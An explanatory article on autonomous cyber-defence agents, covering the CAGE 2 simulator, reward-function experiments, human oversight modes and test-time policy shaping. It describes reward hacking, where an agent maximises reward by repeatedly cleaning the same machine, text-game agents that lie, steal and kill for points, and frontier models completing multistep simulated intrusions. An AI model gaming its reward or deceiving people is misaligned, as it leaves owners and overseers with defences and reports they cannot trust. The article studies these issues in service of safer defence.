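# Human goals, expert knowledge and human-AI teams in autonomous cyber defence

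## What a defence agent does and where people come in

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that observes a computer network and chooses defensive actions itself. It may examine a suspicious machine, set a trap, delete malware, or wipe a machine and rebuild it. Most security products only detect an intrusion and alert a human analyst, who investigates and decides what to do. A joint report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute in London made this distinction, and found that researchers had largely neglected autonomous action in favour of autonomous detection. The report's working definition of autonomous cyber defence covers systems that harden, watch and repair a network "without direct human tasking". It includes only actions within the defended network, so it excludes an agent that strikes back at an attacker's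 own machines.

People still have to decide what a defence agent protects and take responsibility when it shuts down the wrong server. Much of the research on these agents uses one small simulated network, CAGE 2, and an attack on that network shows roughly what the agent does and what it leaves to people.

### One intrusion on the CAGE 2 network

CAGE 2 is the second public competition in the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation series, and it runs in a simulator called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, by the competition's designers (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), describes a company network that supports a factory. User machines sit in one subnet, enterprise servers in another, and the operational server that the factory depends on in a third. The simulated attacker, or red agent, starts each round with full control of one user machine, and the simulated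 defender, or blue agent, can never remove it from that machine. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists five user machines, three enterprise servers, three operational hosts and the operational server, and the defender's own machine brings the total to thirteen. Firewalls stop the user machines from connecting directly to the operational subnet, so the attacker has to go through the enterprise servers.

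At every time step, the defender and the attacker each make one move. The defender can Monitor the whole network or do nothing. It can also Analyse a single machine in depth, place one of eight decoy services on it, Remove malware from it, or Restore it to a known clean state. That makes eleven actions for each of the thirteen machines, plus the two that need no target, for the total of 145 that Kiely and colleagues report.

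The attacker goes through the same five moves on its way to a target. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, worked out from the source code and from experiments what each of them reveals:

| Attacker's move | What the defender sees unprompted | What the defender can usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the machines on a subnet | Nothing | Place decoys |
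| Scan one machine for services | A scan flag on that machine | Place decoys on machines the attacker has yet to scan |
| Exploit a service to get in | An alarm, or just another scan flag if the detection system misses it | Analyse; Remove; Restore |
| Escalate to full control | Nothing | Analyse; Restore |
| Disrupt the machine's services | No new flag | Restore |

Suppose the attacker knows the network layout and targets a user machine, Client 1. In Le and Stadler's model, this machine runs two services. Breaking into the file-transfer service gives the attacker ordinary user rights, while breaking into the remote-login service gives superuser rights at once. Remove works only against ordinary user access, but Analyse returns "compromised" in both cases. If the defender tries Remove, the next observation shows only that it was tried, not whether it worked. Restore would work in either case,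 but it interrupts the machine and lowers the defender's score.

Full control of Client 1 leads the attacker to an enterprise server, from which it can list the rest of the enterprise subnet. It is looking for ENT-2, the only machine in the model that leads to the operational server, so a defender that keeps the attacker off ENT-2 protects the factory. A decoy is a quick way to try this. Kiely and colleagues note that setting one up takes a single step, while the attacker usually needs at least two to find out that it has been fooled. But the attacker chooses its exploit based on the services it found when it scanned, so a decoy set up after the scan is too late for that attempt.

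The operational server has only one service to attack, remote login, and a successful exploit there immediately gives the attacker superuser rights. Remove is then useless, which leaves the defender with Restore. Restore interrupts the service the defender is protecting and doesn't erase what the attacker learned from its scan. In the model, the whole route takes fifteen attacker moves if nothing goes wrong, and the shortest rounds in the competition last thirty.

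Security professionals use the term "CIA triad" for three goals that can conflict: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (outsiders cannot alter data or systems) and availability (the people who need a service can use it). Restoring a server protects confidentiality and integrity but reduces availability.

### From written rules to a learned policy

A firewall compares each connection with a fixed list of conditions and allows or blocks it. The firewalls on this network work correctly throughout the attack, but the attacker never needs a forbidden connection. A scripted playbook goes further by prescribing a response, such as isolating a server when a particular alarm fires on it and then notifying the analyst on duty. But its author has to decide in advance what should happen in every case, including when Analyse reports a compromise and nobody can tell which kind.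 According to Le and Stadler, research turned to defenders that learn because expert-written rules need upkeep as systems keep changing.

Through reinforcement learning, such a defender learns a policy, the rule that turns what it observes into probabilities over its possible actions. At each step of a round, a reward function returns a number, here a penalty that grows with the machines the attacker controls, with each Restore, and above all with disruption of the operational server. At first the agent's choices are close to random. After each batch of rounds, the learning algorithm adjusts a neural network to make actions that led to smaller total penalties more likely. Most entrants used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any one adjustment can move the policy. One of Le and Stadler's training runs consisted of 400 adjustments, each based on 100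 rounds of 100 steps, for a total of four million moves. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that this training has to happen in a simulator or something close to one, because nobody can rebuild a working company network thousands of times.

The harder part is that the agent never sees the true state of the network. The standard mathematical description of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The network is in some state $s$ that covers every machine, the defender takes an action $d$, the state changes with known probabilities, and the defender receives an observation $o$ that only hints at the result. The best it can do is hold a belief, a probability for each possible state, and revise it at every step:

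$$b_t(s') = \eta \; Z(o_t \mid s', d_{t-1}) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, d_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum applies the transition probabilities $P$ to the defender's previous belief. The factor $Z$ then gives more weight to states that were more likely to produce the observation, and $\eta$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. For instance, after a second scan flag on Client 1, the defender should consider a missed exploit more likely, but not certain.

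CAGE 2 has roughly $10^{39}$ states, so nobody can compute this sum directly. Le and Stadler approximate it with a particle filter, which keeps a collection of guessed states, runs each one forward in the simulator, and discards those whose simulated observation does not match the real one. Their agent then feeds one of the surviving guesses to a policy trained with PPO. Over 100 steps against an attacker that explores the network machine by machine, it scored −11.56 on average, where zero is perfect, compared with −16.6 for CARDIFF, the top entry on the competition leaderboard. The gap was much smaller against the attacker that heads straight for its target, at −12.82 compared with −13.76. This is roughly what one would expect if a good guess about the attacker's position helps most when its route is hard to predict. However, the filter depends on a simulator that reproduces the network,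 its sensors and the attacker's habits. The defender has exactly that in CAGE 2, but would have at best an approximation on a real network.

The sensors are a weak point. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes simulated ordinary users whose activity sets off false positives. Oesch and colleagues nevertheless describe the default setting as perfect visibility of the attacker's actions. This is hard to reconcile with the missed exploits in Le and Stadler's model. When Oesch and colleagues used detection rates they considered realistic, such as 50% for a new user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session, the agent's performance changed. They warn that an agent trained on the wrong rates may fail on a real network.

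Kiely and colleagues compared the competition entries and found that three of the best had learned quite different ways to defend the same network. One mostly analysed machines and removed the attacker early, while the other two placed decoys throughout the network. Their scores were similar, so an operator cannot tell from the score alone how an agent will behave.

### What runs today, and how fast attacks have become

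CSET and the Turing Institute found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use at the time of their joint report. In 2024 Oesch and colleagues could still write that autonomous cyber agents were "not used in practice", but that claim now has to be split into two.

Security teams now use agents built on large language models in their daily work. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies use language models to explain malicious code to analysts and suggest next steps. It also reports that agents from the firm Dropzone AI automate the first sorting of alerts in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of its research platform, and its staff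 fixed several real ones. In these examples, the software mostly reads, sorts and recommends.

Research on agents that learn by reinforcement to drive an intruder out of a network, however, still centres on simulators. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a later benchmark in the same series, which is also simulated, and cites 2026 work on moving trained agents from simulation to real systems. Emulation is an intermediate stage in which the agent acts on actual virtual machines instead of a program's description of them. CybORG has an emulator that runs on rented cloud computers, but a good result there would not show whether the agent can cope with another organisation's network.

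Meanwhile, AI models have become better at attacking networks. AISI built a test range called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI says real attacks of this kind, with dozens of steps across many machines, take human experts hours, days or weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. AISI had also shortened its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the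 first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, both models beat even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

These results come from controlled tests in which the models had explicit instructions and access to the network from the start. The tests measured steps completed rather than time taken, so they are indirect evidence about speed. They do show that a model can complete a long intrusion without a person choosing each move. Such an attacker can keep working overnight, when a defence that relies on an analyst for every response very often has to pause.

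### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe how much an agent may do alone in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a person or machine observes, decides and acts.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. On the CAGE 2 network, for example, the agent might conclude that the attacker has reached the operational server and propose restoring it. The server would keep running until an analyst agreed to the interruption.

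With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. For example, the agent might remove malware from user machines whenever it finds any, while an operator watches the list of actions and stops the agent if it starts on the laptop of someone giving a presentation.

When the human is out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the agent's actions as they happen. For example, the agent might move decoys around the enterprise subnet all night, and staff would read the log in the morning.

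One agent can work in all three ways at once, because the sensible arrangement depends on the action. Misplacing a decoy does little harm, but needlessly restoring the operational server stops a factory. An autonomy mode is a setting that determines which actions need approval, and an operator can change it as an attack develops. In CSET's vision of a mature system, the agent makes high-stakes decisions without prior approval, though only within authorised bounds. Most of the people CSET consulted thought that partial autonomy would have to come first.

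### Where people enter

Even an agent that nobody supervises during an attack depends on people before and after the attack. People set defence agents' goals, pass on what they know, check the agents' behaviour, and work alongside them during incidents.

Setting goals starts with deciding how much weight to give confidentiality, integrity and availability (the CIA triad). Oesch and colleagues expect a company that handles card payments to put confidentiality first, while another might prefer to keep its service running even with an intruder still inside. A learning agent's priorities come only from its reward function, so whoever sets the numbers in that function makes this decision, perhaps without noticing.

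Besides setting goals, people can contribute knowledge of how to reach them. A network engineer could see from a diagram that ENT-2 is the machine to hold, whereas an agent that starts from nothing has to learn this by repeatedly losing the operational server. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, criticise existing methods for offering few ways to include such knowledge. They wrote down by hand which parts of the network affect which others, and used this to rule out pointless actions. Their program then needed less than 15 seconds of search to match defenders that had trained for hours. The time saved is impressive, but it depends on an accurate model of the network, which people had to supply.

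Checking is difficult because a trained neural network contains no list of rules to read. Kiely and colleagues charted how often each competition agent used each type of action, and two of the agents had very similar charts. They could not conclude that the two followed similar strategies, because the charts did not show the situations in which the agents had acted. For anyone who must approve such an agent, whether it would ever restore the operational server on a false alarm matters more than how often it restores servers. CSET also wants agents to log their decisions and reasons, so that people can later review actions that happened too fast to follow.

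During an incident, the operator needs enough information to know what is going on and the means to redirect the agent or switch it off. CSET calls these observability and directability. For example, an engineer who logs in at three in the morning to repair a server can look like an intruder. The analyst on duty may know who it is, and has to be able to tell the agent before it wipes the machine. Neither observability nor directability helps much if the organisation has not decided who may use them and when. Oesch and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied which automated actions the written policies of security operations centres would allow.

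## Goals written as rewards: the Alan Turing Institute's experiments

Since 2023, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute have published experiments in which they change the numbers in a defence agent's reward function and measure how the trained agents behave. Their main result is that training with a very simple reward can produce a better defender than training with a detailed one. On the CAGE 2 network, though, which defender is better depends heavily on which machines the owner cares about.

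### The CAGE 2 reward, term by term

After every step, the simulator works out the defender's reward from four terms. In the version that Kiely and colleagues published, with shorter symbols, it reads:

$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - v - r - 10\,i$$

Here $h$ is the number of ordinary machines under the attacker's full control, including the three operational hosts as well as the user machines. The formula subtracts one for the user machine that the attacker holds from the start. $v$ is the number of servers under the attacker's full control, $r$ is 1 if the defender restored a machine in that step and 0 otherwise, and $i$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server and 0 otherwise. An attacker with only ordinary user access to a machine does not lower the defender's reward. The best possible total is zero, for a round in which the attacker gains full control of no new machines and the defender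 never restores one.

Suppose the attacker has full control of one extra user machine and one enterprise server. If the defender does nothing, the step costs 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Restoring the server costs 1 but removes the server's own penalty, so this step also costs 1.1, and each later step costs 1 less for as long as the server stays clean. If the defender restores the user machine instead, the step costs 2, and each later step costs only 0.1 less. Over $k$ clean steps, counting the first, restoring the user machine gains

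$$0.1\,k - 1$$

which is positive only if the machine stays clean for more than ten steps. It may well not. The attacker still has its scan results, so it can exploit the machine and escalate again in two moves. Judged by these two terms alone, the agent should leave the user machine in the attacker's hands.

This is a strange lesson for a defender, because the attacker's route to the factory begins on the user machines. One disruption of the operational server carries the same penalty as a user machine that stays compromised for a hundred steps. An agent that maximises its total reward over a whole round can learn that a compromised user machine may lead to such a disruption, but the immediate penalty for each restore discourages it from restoring the machine.

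In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) list the ten-step equivalence as one of several sources of bias in the formula. Operational hosts carry the same penalty as user machines, although they are closer to the target. Enterprise servers carry the same penalty as the operational server. All user machines carry the same penalty, although some are easier to break into. The designers may not have intended any of these comparisons, but they follow from combining everything into one number.

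The original software did not match the reward formula. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine. Agents trained on that version therefore learned from a different reward than the one the formula specified.

### Changing the numbers

The team's first experiments kept the structure of the formula and changed the size of the penalties. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) retrained the design of the winning CAGE 2 entry on a corrected version of the simulator. They trained 15 agents for each set of penalties and scored them all with the original reward so that the results were comparable.

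Dividing every penalty by ten should make no difference to an ideal learner, because all the trade-offs stay the same. Both sets of agents did average about −16 over 100 steps against the attacker that heads straight for the operational server. But against the attacker that explores the network machine by machine, the agents with the smaller penalties averaged −43.7, compared with −17.0 for those with the original penalties. The researchers suggest that tiny, infrequent penalties give the learning algorithm too weak a signal. Multiplying every penalty by ten did little harm, but when they multiplied only the two larger penalties and left the 0.1 penalty unchanged, the average against the exploring attacker fell to −42.2.

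So two reward functions can express the same priorities and still produce defenders of very different quality. To predict what an agent will do, a reader has to know how it was trained as well as its reward function.

### Reward hacking and safe shaping

A bigger worry is that the agent learns to do what the reward function rewards rather than what its owner wanted. This is usually called reward hacking. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, describe it as an agent maximising its reward without learning a valid way to defend the network. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes the target.

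For example, suppose an engineer rewards the agent for doing its job by adding a bonus of 1 every time it cleans a compromised machine. An agent that lets the attacker back in can collect the bonus again, so the policy that earns the most reward may be to clean the same machine over and over.

In their 2023 experiments, Bates and colleagues tested for something similar by adding a positive reward, either 0.1 or 1, to every step that would otherwise have scored zero. The team reports that the agent kept scanning machines that could be compromised, though the bonus might have led it to stop. The smaller bonus made little difference, while the larger one led to worse defence against the exploring attacker. The result is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one kind of bonus in one simulator.

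There is a way to add hints that provably can't change which policy is best. It goes by the name of potential-based shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell published the proof in 1999. The designer first gives every state $s$ of the network a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which says how promising that state is. For each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, the agent then receives an extra reward

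$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. In the discounted sum of these extras over a round, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potentials of the starting and final states remain in the sum. The agent can't influence the starting state, and the designer can set the final state's potential to zero. Every policy therefore gets the same total from the extra rewards, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

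If the potential is minus the number of compromised machines, the agent loses $\gamma$ when the attacker takes a machine. Cleaning that machine one step later earns the agent 1, which discounting reduces to $\gamma$. The loss and gain cancel, so repeatedly cleaning the same machine earns nothing.

The CAGE 2 penalties don't have this form, since they penalise states and actions directly. They make up the goal itself, so shaping theory offers no way to check whether they are the right ones. The method may also be impractical in cyber defence, because the potential depends on the true state of the network and the defender sees only part of that state. Bates and colleagues regard it as an open question whether anyone can construct a suitable function under those conditions.

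### Five rewards in two simulators

The 2026 study takes a different approach and throws most of the formula away. Bates and colleagues distinguish dense rewards, which attach numbers to many different states and actions, from sparse rewards, which respond only to one or two outcomes. (The terms are slippery. In 2023 the same team called the CAGE 2 reward sparse, because the agent only occasionally receives a penalty.)

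Most of the experiments used Yawning Titan, a simulator that reduces a network to nodes and links. The researchers arranged 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes in a line and let the attacker in at a fixed point. At each step the attacker had a 90% chance of attacking, and its attacks always succeeded. The defender could scan the network or restore a node, and in an extended version it could also place a decoy.

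For a more realistic test, the team used MiniCAGE, a fast rewrite of CAGE 2 by Emerson and colleagues. To check that it behaved like the original, they ran six pairings of attacker and defender for 500 rounds in each simulator, and the scores matched almost perfectly.

| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 for each step with no compromised node | +1 for each step with no compromised machine and the attacker still in the user subnet |
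| Sparse negative | −1 for each step with every node compromised | −1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | Not used |
| Complex dense | −1 per compromised node, plus charges such as 0.5 for a restore and 0.25 for a decoy | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

For each reward in each setting, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from different random starting points and tested each for 1,000 rounds of 100 steps. They used PPO, then repeated the main experiments with a second algorithm, DQN, which learns to estimate how much each action is worth. The whole project took about 1,478 processor days.

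### Counting what happens within a step

Because the agents were trained on five different rewards, the team could not compare them by the rewards they earned and needed an independent measure. The team also had to deal with a flaw in how simulators calculate scores.

In the standard version of both simulators, the attacker moves first in each step, the defender moves second, and then the simulator computes the reward. If the attacker compromises a machine and the defender restores it immediately, the network is clean when the simulator computes the reward, so the penalty for a compromised machine is the same as if there had been no break-in.

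The ground truth score corrects this. It takes the number of compromised machines in the middle of the step and the number at the end, and keeps the larger:

$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\; m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

If the attacker holds three nodes halfway through a step and two at the end, the score is 3, and lower scores are better. When the attacker moves first in Yawning Titan, even a perfect defender averages 0.9, because the attacker breaks in on 90% of the steps. When the defender moves first and has decoys, a perfect defender can reach zero. Counting every node equally makes the score independent of the five rewards, but it is still a choice about what matters.

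In Yawning Titan, the choice of reward made a large difference. When decoys were available, agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward allowed an average of 2.00 compromised nodes across all network sizes and turn orders. The sparse positive reward came second with 2.69. The complex dense reward, which resembles what most simulators use, led to 6.21, and the dense negative reward to 6.29. The sparse negative reward did worst, with 10.29. On the 50-node network with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of the two best sparse rewards defended perfectly, while no agent trained on a dense reward did.

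The sparse positive agents' way of defending was less impressive. When the attacker moved first, they restored a node on every one of the 100 steps, compared with about 81 steps for agents trained on the complex dense reward. Their reward did not penalise restoring a node. On a real network, this would mean continuously wiping and rebuilding machines, which operators would not accept.

### When nobody takes turns

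Real attackers don't wait for the defender to finish, so the team also randomised the order of moves, which sometimes let the attacker act twice before the defender could respond. The defender did worse under every reward. It averaged 4.50 and 6.91 compromised nodes with the two best sparse rewards, and 11.75 and 13.24 with the dense negative and complex dense rewards.

On the 50-node network, even agents trained on sparse rewards did poorly on average, losing 18.04 nodes with the positive-negative version and 26.98 with the positive one. But the best agent from each of these two groups lost only 0.94, so a nearly perfect defence existed that training usually failed to find. The best agents trained on dense rewards still lost about 27 nodes.

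Changing the order left the ranking of the rewards mostly the same but changed their scores. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend random order as the default for testing. They also want researchers to re-evaluate earlier published results with the ground truth score, because the ranking of some agents would probably change.

### Are the simpler agents better aligned?

Bates and colleagues go further than saying that sparse rewards keep more machines clean. They claim that the resulting policies can be better aligned with what defenders want, and that they use costly actions sparingly although nothing penalises those actions. The evidence comes from MiniCAGE, against the attacker that heads straight for the operational server:

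| Average per 100-step round, unless stated otherwise | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines per step (ground truth score) | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| The same in the worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Times the attacker gained full control of the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
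| Times it gained full control of an enterprise server | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Times it gained full control of a user machine | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Restores | 66.3 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| Restores of user machines | 62.9 | 62.9 | 16.3 |

On average the sparse positive agents did better, but only by about a tenth of a machine, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Sparse positive agents mostly confined the attacker to the user machines, which they restored repeatedly. Agents trained on the standard reward spent most of their restores on the enterprise servers, much as the formula would suggest, and the attacker kept returning there.

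The sparse positive agents did worse on the two measures a cautious owner might check first. Against them, the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often, and in the worst 5% of results it held more than three machines instead of two. Although the positive-negative reward explicitly penalises disruptions, agents trained with it suffered even more of them.

Results are also mixed on the official CAGE 2 score. Per step, the sparse positive agents had a slightly better median than the agents trained on that score (−0.97 against −1.09) but a clearly worse mean (−1.37 against −0.99). The counts reported by Bates and colleagues don't support their explanation that the worse mean comes from occasional disruptions, each of which loses 10 points. The sparse positive agents had a quarter of a disruption more per round, which accounts for only 2.5 points. The gap between the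 means is 38 points per round, even though these agents lost about 19 fewer points on restores.

The missing points probably come from servers that the attacker held for a long time. The table counts how often the attacker gained full control, not how long it kept control, so a break-in that lasted fifty steps would count once. The sparse positive reward could encourage such long break-ins, because the agent gets nothing once one machine is compromised and its reward doesn't fall further if the attacker takes three more.

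Whether the sparse positive agents are better aligned therefore depends on the owner. A factory whose production line stops when the operational server fails would choose the agents trained on the standard reward, which had 0.03 disruptions per round, compared with 0.28 for the sparse positive agents. A company that stores customer records on its enterprise servers might prefer the sparse positive agents, which cut the number of takeovers there from 21.80 to 1.31, but it would first want to know how long those takeovers lasted, because one long takeover can be enough to copy a database. An office whose staff need their own computers all day would be unhappy with the sparse positive agents, because they restored a user machine on 63 steps out of 100.

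Bates and colleagues consider whether the best way to protect the operational server at all costs is to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep the attacker stuck there. They call this untenable in practice. It would be for many companies, but that is a judgement about what a network is for, and it can't be derived from the ground truth score or the CAGE 2 formula.

The standard reward may also not have had a fair test. A mean of −0.99 per step is about −99 per round. The strongest competition entries scored between roughly −11 and −14 against the same attacker, and the agents that Bates and colleagues trained on the same formula in 2023 scored about −16. Every restore subtracts 1 from the score, so an agent that averages −16 cannot average more than 16 restores per round, while the 2026 agents made 86. Their constant restoring therefore looks more like the result of training that stopped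 at a mediocre policy than an unavoidable result of the formula. The 2026 study did not search for the best training settings, because Bates and colleagues had found the defaults sufficient. It shows that the sparse reward is easier to learn from under those settings, but not that a well-trained agent with the standard reward would lose.

### Why so simple a reward can work

Sparse rewards can make reinforcement learning difficult. A robot rewarded only after stacking ten bricks may never do so by accident, and then it has nothing to learn from. Cyber defence has an unusual advantage because a round starts with the network clean or almost clean. The agent is already at its goal and earns +1 from the first steps, even while acting at random, so it only has to learn what makes the reward stop.

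The same reasoning explains why the sparse negative reward failed. Early in training, the agent often loses the whole network and is penalised each time. As it improves, such losses and their penalties become rare, leaving the agent little to learn from while its defence is still poor.

The number of outcomes that a reward distinguishes seems to matter more than its sign. Bates and colleagues tested the effect of sign on ten-node networks by subtracting 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that the agent got 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. These agents did about as well as the originals in most settings. The researchers also made the dense negative reward positive, giving +1 for each clean node, and it performed about as badly as the other dense rewards. In a further test, however, the sign and size of the reward did affect PPO's learning, and the team had to modify the algorithm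 before it could handle the shifted rewards.

The advantage disappears when the agent rarely sees a clean network. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes such a case. The defender moved first and had no decoys, so the network was clean at the end of a step only if the attacker did nothing, which happened 10% of the time. The dense reward then performed better on networks of ten nodes or more. At 20 nodes, agents trained with the dense reward allowed 2.88 compromised nodes, compared with 6.98 for those trained with the sparse positive reward.

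This exception could matter a great deal outside the simulator. A large organisation may always have an infected laptop somewhere. If its training simulator reproduced this, an agent rewarded only for a perfectly clean network would earn almost nothing. The designers would have to settle for a weaker goal, such as clean servers, and decide again which machines count. They would also have to rely on a simulator for the ground truth score, since nobody knows exactly which machines an intruder controls on a real network.

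### Giving reasons for the numbers

In November 2025, 25 specialists from universities, companies and government met online to discuss how to build better training environments. Hicks and colleagues, from organisations including Microsoft, the US National Security Agency and the Turing Institute, published practical guidance based on the results in April 2026.

They advise developers to specify the network, the assets to protect, the business requirements and the expected attackers before writing a reward function. Developers should then justify each part of the reward by the defensive goal and document the reasons. They should also check which states and actions receive the same reward, for example restoring a user machine and restoring an operational server. The same advice applies if a language model drafts the reward, or if an operator reweights an agent after training, as *Alignment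 of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) proposes. An engineer who had followed this advice for CAGE 2 would have had to write down why a restore carries the same penalty as ten steps of an attacker on a user machine, and might have changed the number.

The guidance also recommends sparse rewards where the agent can feasibly reach the goal. The evidence cited for this is Hicks, Bates and Mavroudis's own papers, so it isn't independent support for the 2026 experiments. The advice on evaluation is better supported. It tells developers not to rely on average reward alone, but to check how often the attacker gets into each machine and where the defender acts. In MiniCAGE, these checks showed how differently two agents with nearly the same average reward behaved.

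Poor documentation has already distorted comparisons between agents. In CAGE 4, the later benchmark in the series, the defending team loses one point for every restore, but the published reward tables omit this penalty. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* found that the penalty made up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two agents that researchers use as baselines. KEEP trails the other by 50.89 points, of which 40.3 come from restores, but a reader with only the documentation would conclude that KEEP is much worse at keeping attackers out. The simulator also applies the penalty when it doesn't carry out a restore because the agent is still busy with an earlier action.

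## Changing an agent's priorities during an attack: Kitware's policy shaping

Training gives a defence agent no incentive to protect a server that its reward function leaves out. If a company adds a payroll database a month after training, or decides during an intrusion that customer records matter more than the production line, the agent will carry on as before. Retraining it takes too long to help. O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, needed about four hours on a data-centre graphics processor to train each policy for an enlarged CAGE 2 network.

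Researchers at the US software company Kitware leave the trained agent unchanged and adjust its choices while it runs. At every step, their software calculates a second set of probabilities, which favours actions that protect the operator's top priority, and mixes it with the agent's own. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* calls this test-time policy shaping. In machine learning, "test time" means the period after training.

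### A technique from text games

In 2013, Griffith and colleagues introduced policy shaping, which uses human feedback to adjust an agent's action probabilities instead of its reward. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, applied the idea to agents that were already trained. These agents played text adventure games for points and tended to lie, steal and kill to get them. Classifiers trained on labelled scenes estimated which available actions involved behaviour such as deception, and the software lowered the probability of those actions.

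At full strength, shaping cut the agents' score from 29.7% of the available points to 11.9%, about the same as the 12.0% earned by an agent that picked actions at random. Agents trained with a penalty for harmful actions earned 27.7%. But shaping was better at reducing killing, the behaviour it targeted. The shaped agents killed half as often as the random agent, while the penalised agents killed about as often as it did.

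Mujtaba and colleagues also applied the method in reverse to the penalised agents, which brought violations for deception and killing close to the level of agents trained only for points. They rightly present this as flexibility, but on a company network it also means that anyone who gains control of the setting can steer the defence agent away from the important servers as easily as towards them.

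### From scores to probabilities

The Kitware team took the scenario for its cyber-defence experiments from *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025). Employees of a fictional company log in through an authentication server, enter their hours on a web server, and fetch payslips from a database server. These three servers are added to the 13 machines of CAGE 2, for a total of 16. Each aim in the CIA triad has its own set of servers: authentication and database for confidentiality, authentication and web for integrity, and all three for availability. The team left the three servers out of the CAGE 2 reward, so the trained agent neglects them by design.

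Take an operator who puts confidentiality first. The software gives each possible action $a$ a score $z(a)$ for the damage it would prevent or repair on the authentication and database servers in the next step. It compares this score with a target $\tau$, the highest score attainable, and measures the distance between them. The general formula allows for several aims, numbered $i$:

$$d(a) = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(z_i(a) - \tau_i\right)^2}$$

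With one aim, the distance is just the shortfall from the target. The software then turns distances into probabilities, so that an action with a smaller shortfall becomes more likely. The result is the alignment policy:

$$\pi_{\text{align}}(a) = \frac{e^{-d(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-d(a')}}$$

Finally, a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 mixes the alignment policy with the trained one:

$$\pi(a) = (1 - \alpha)\,\pi_{\text{trained}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a)$$

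Imagine that the agent has only two options: restore an enterprise server on the route to the factory, or restore the database server. The trained policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, because its reward counts the enterprise server and ignores the database. For confidentiality, restoring the database server hits the target exactly, while restoring the enterprise server falls short by 2.2. Since $e^{0} = 1$ and $e^{-2.2} \approx 0.11$, the alignment policy gives the enterprise server 0.1 and the database server 0.9. In the mix, the probability of restoring the database server is

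$$0.2\,(1 - \alpha) + 0.9\,\alpha = 0.2 + 0.7\,\alpha$$

which passes one half at $\alpha = 0.3 / 0.7 \approx 0.43$. Below that value the agent prefers the enterprise server, and above it the database server. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the odds are 0.55 to 0.45.

If the agent draws its actions at random from the mix, this is the same as tossing a weighted coin at every step to choose between the two policies. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent therefore follows each policy on about half the steps, rather than looking for actions that serve both purposes. This could easily break up a defence that needs several moves in a row.

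The scale of the scores also affects how strongly the alignment policy favours actions that hit the target. The 16-machine network offers 178 actions. If six of them hit the target and the rest fell short by 1, the six would share only 9% of the probability. If the rest fell short by 10, the six would share more than 99%. An operator who lowered the penalty attached to each server would therefore weaken the alignment policy without changing $\alpha$.

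### Shaping only when a server is hit

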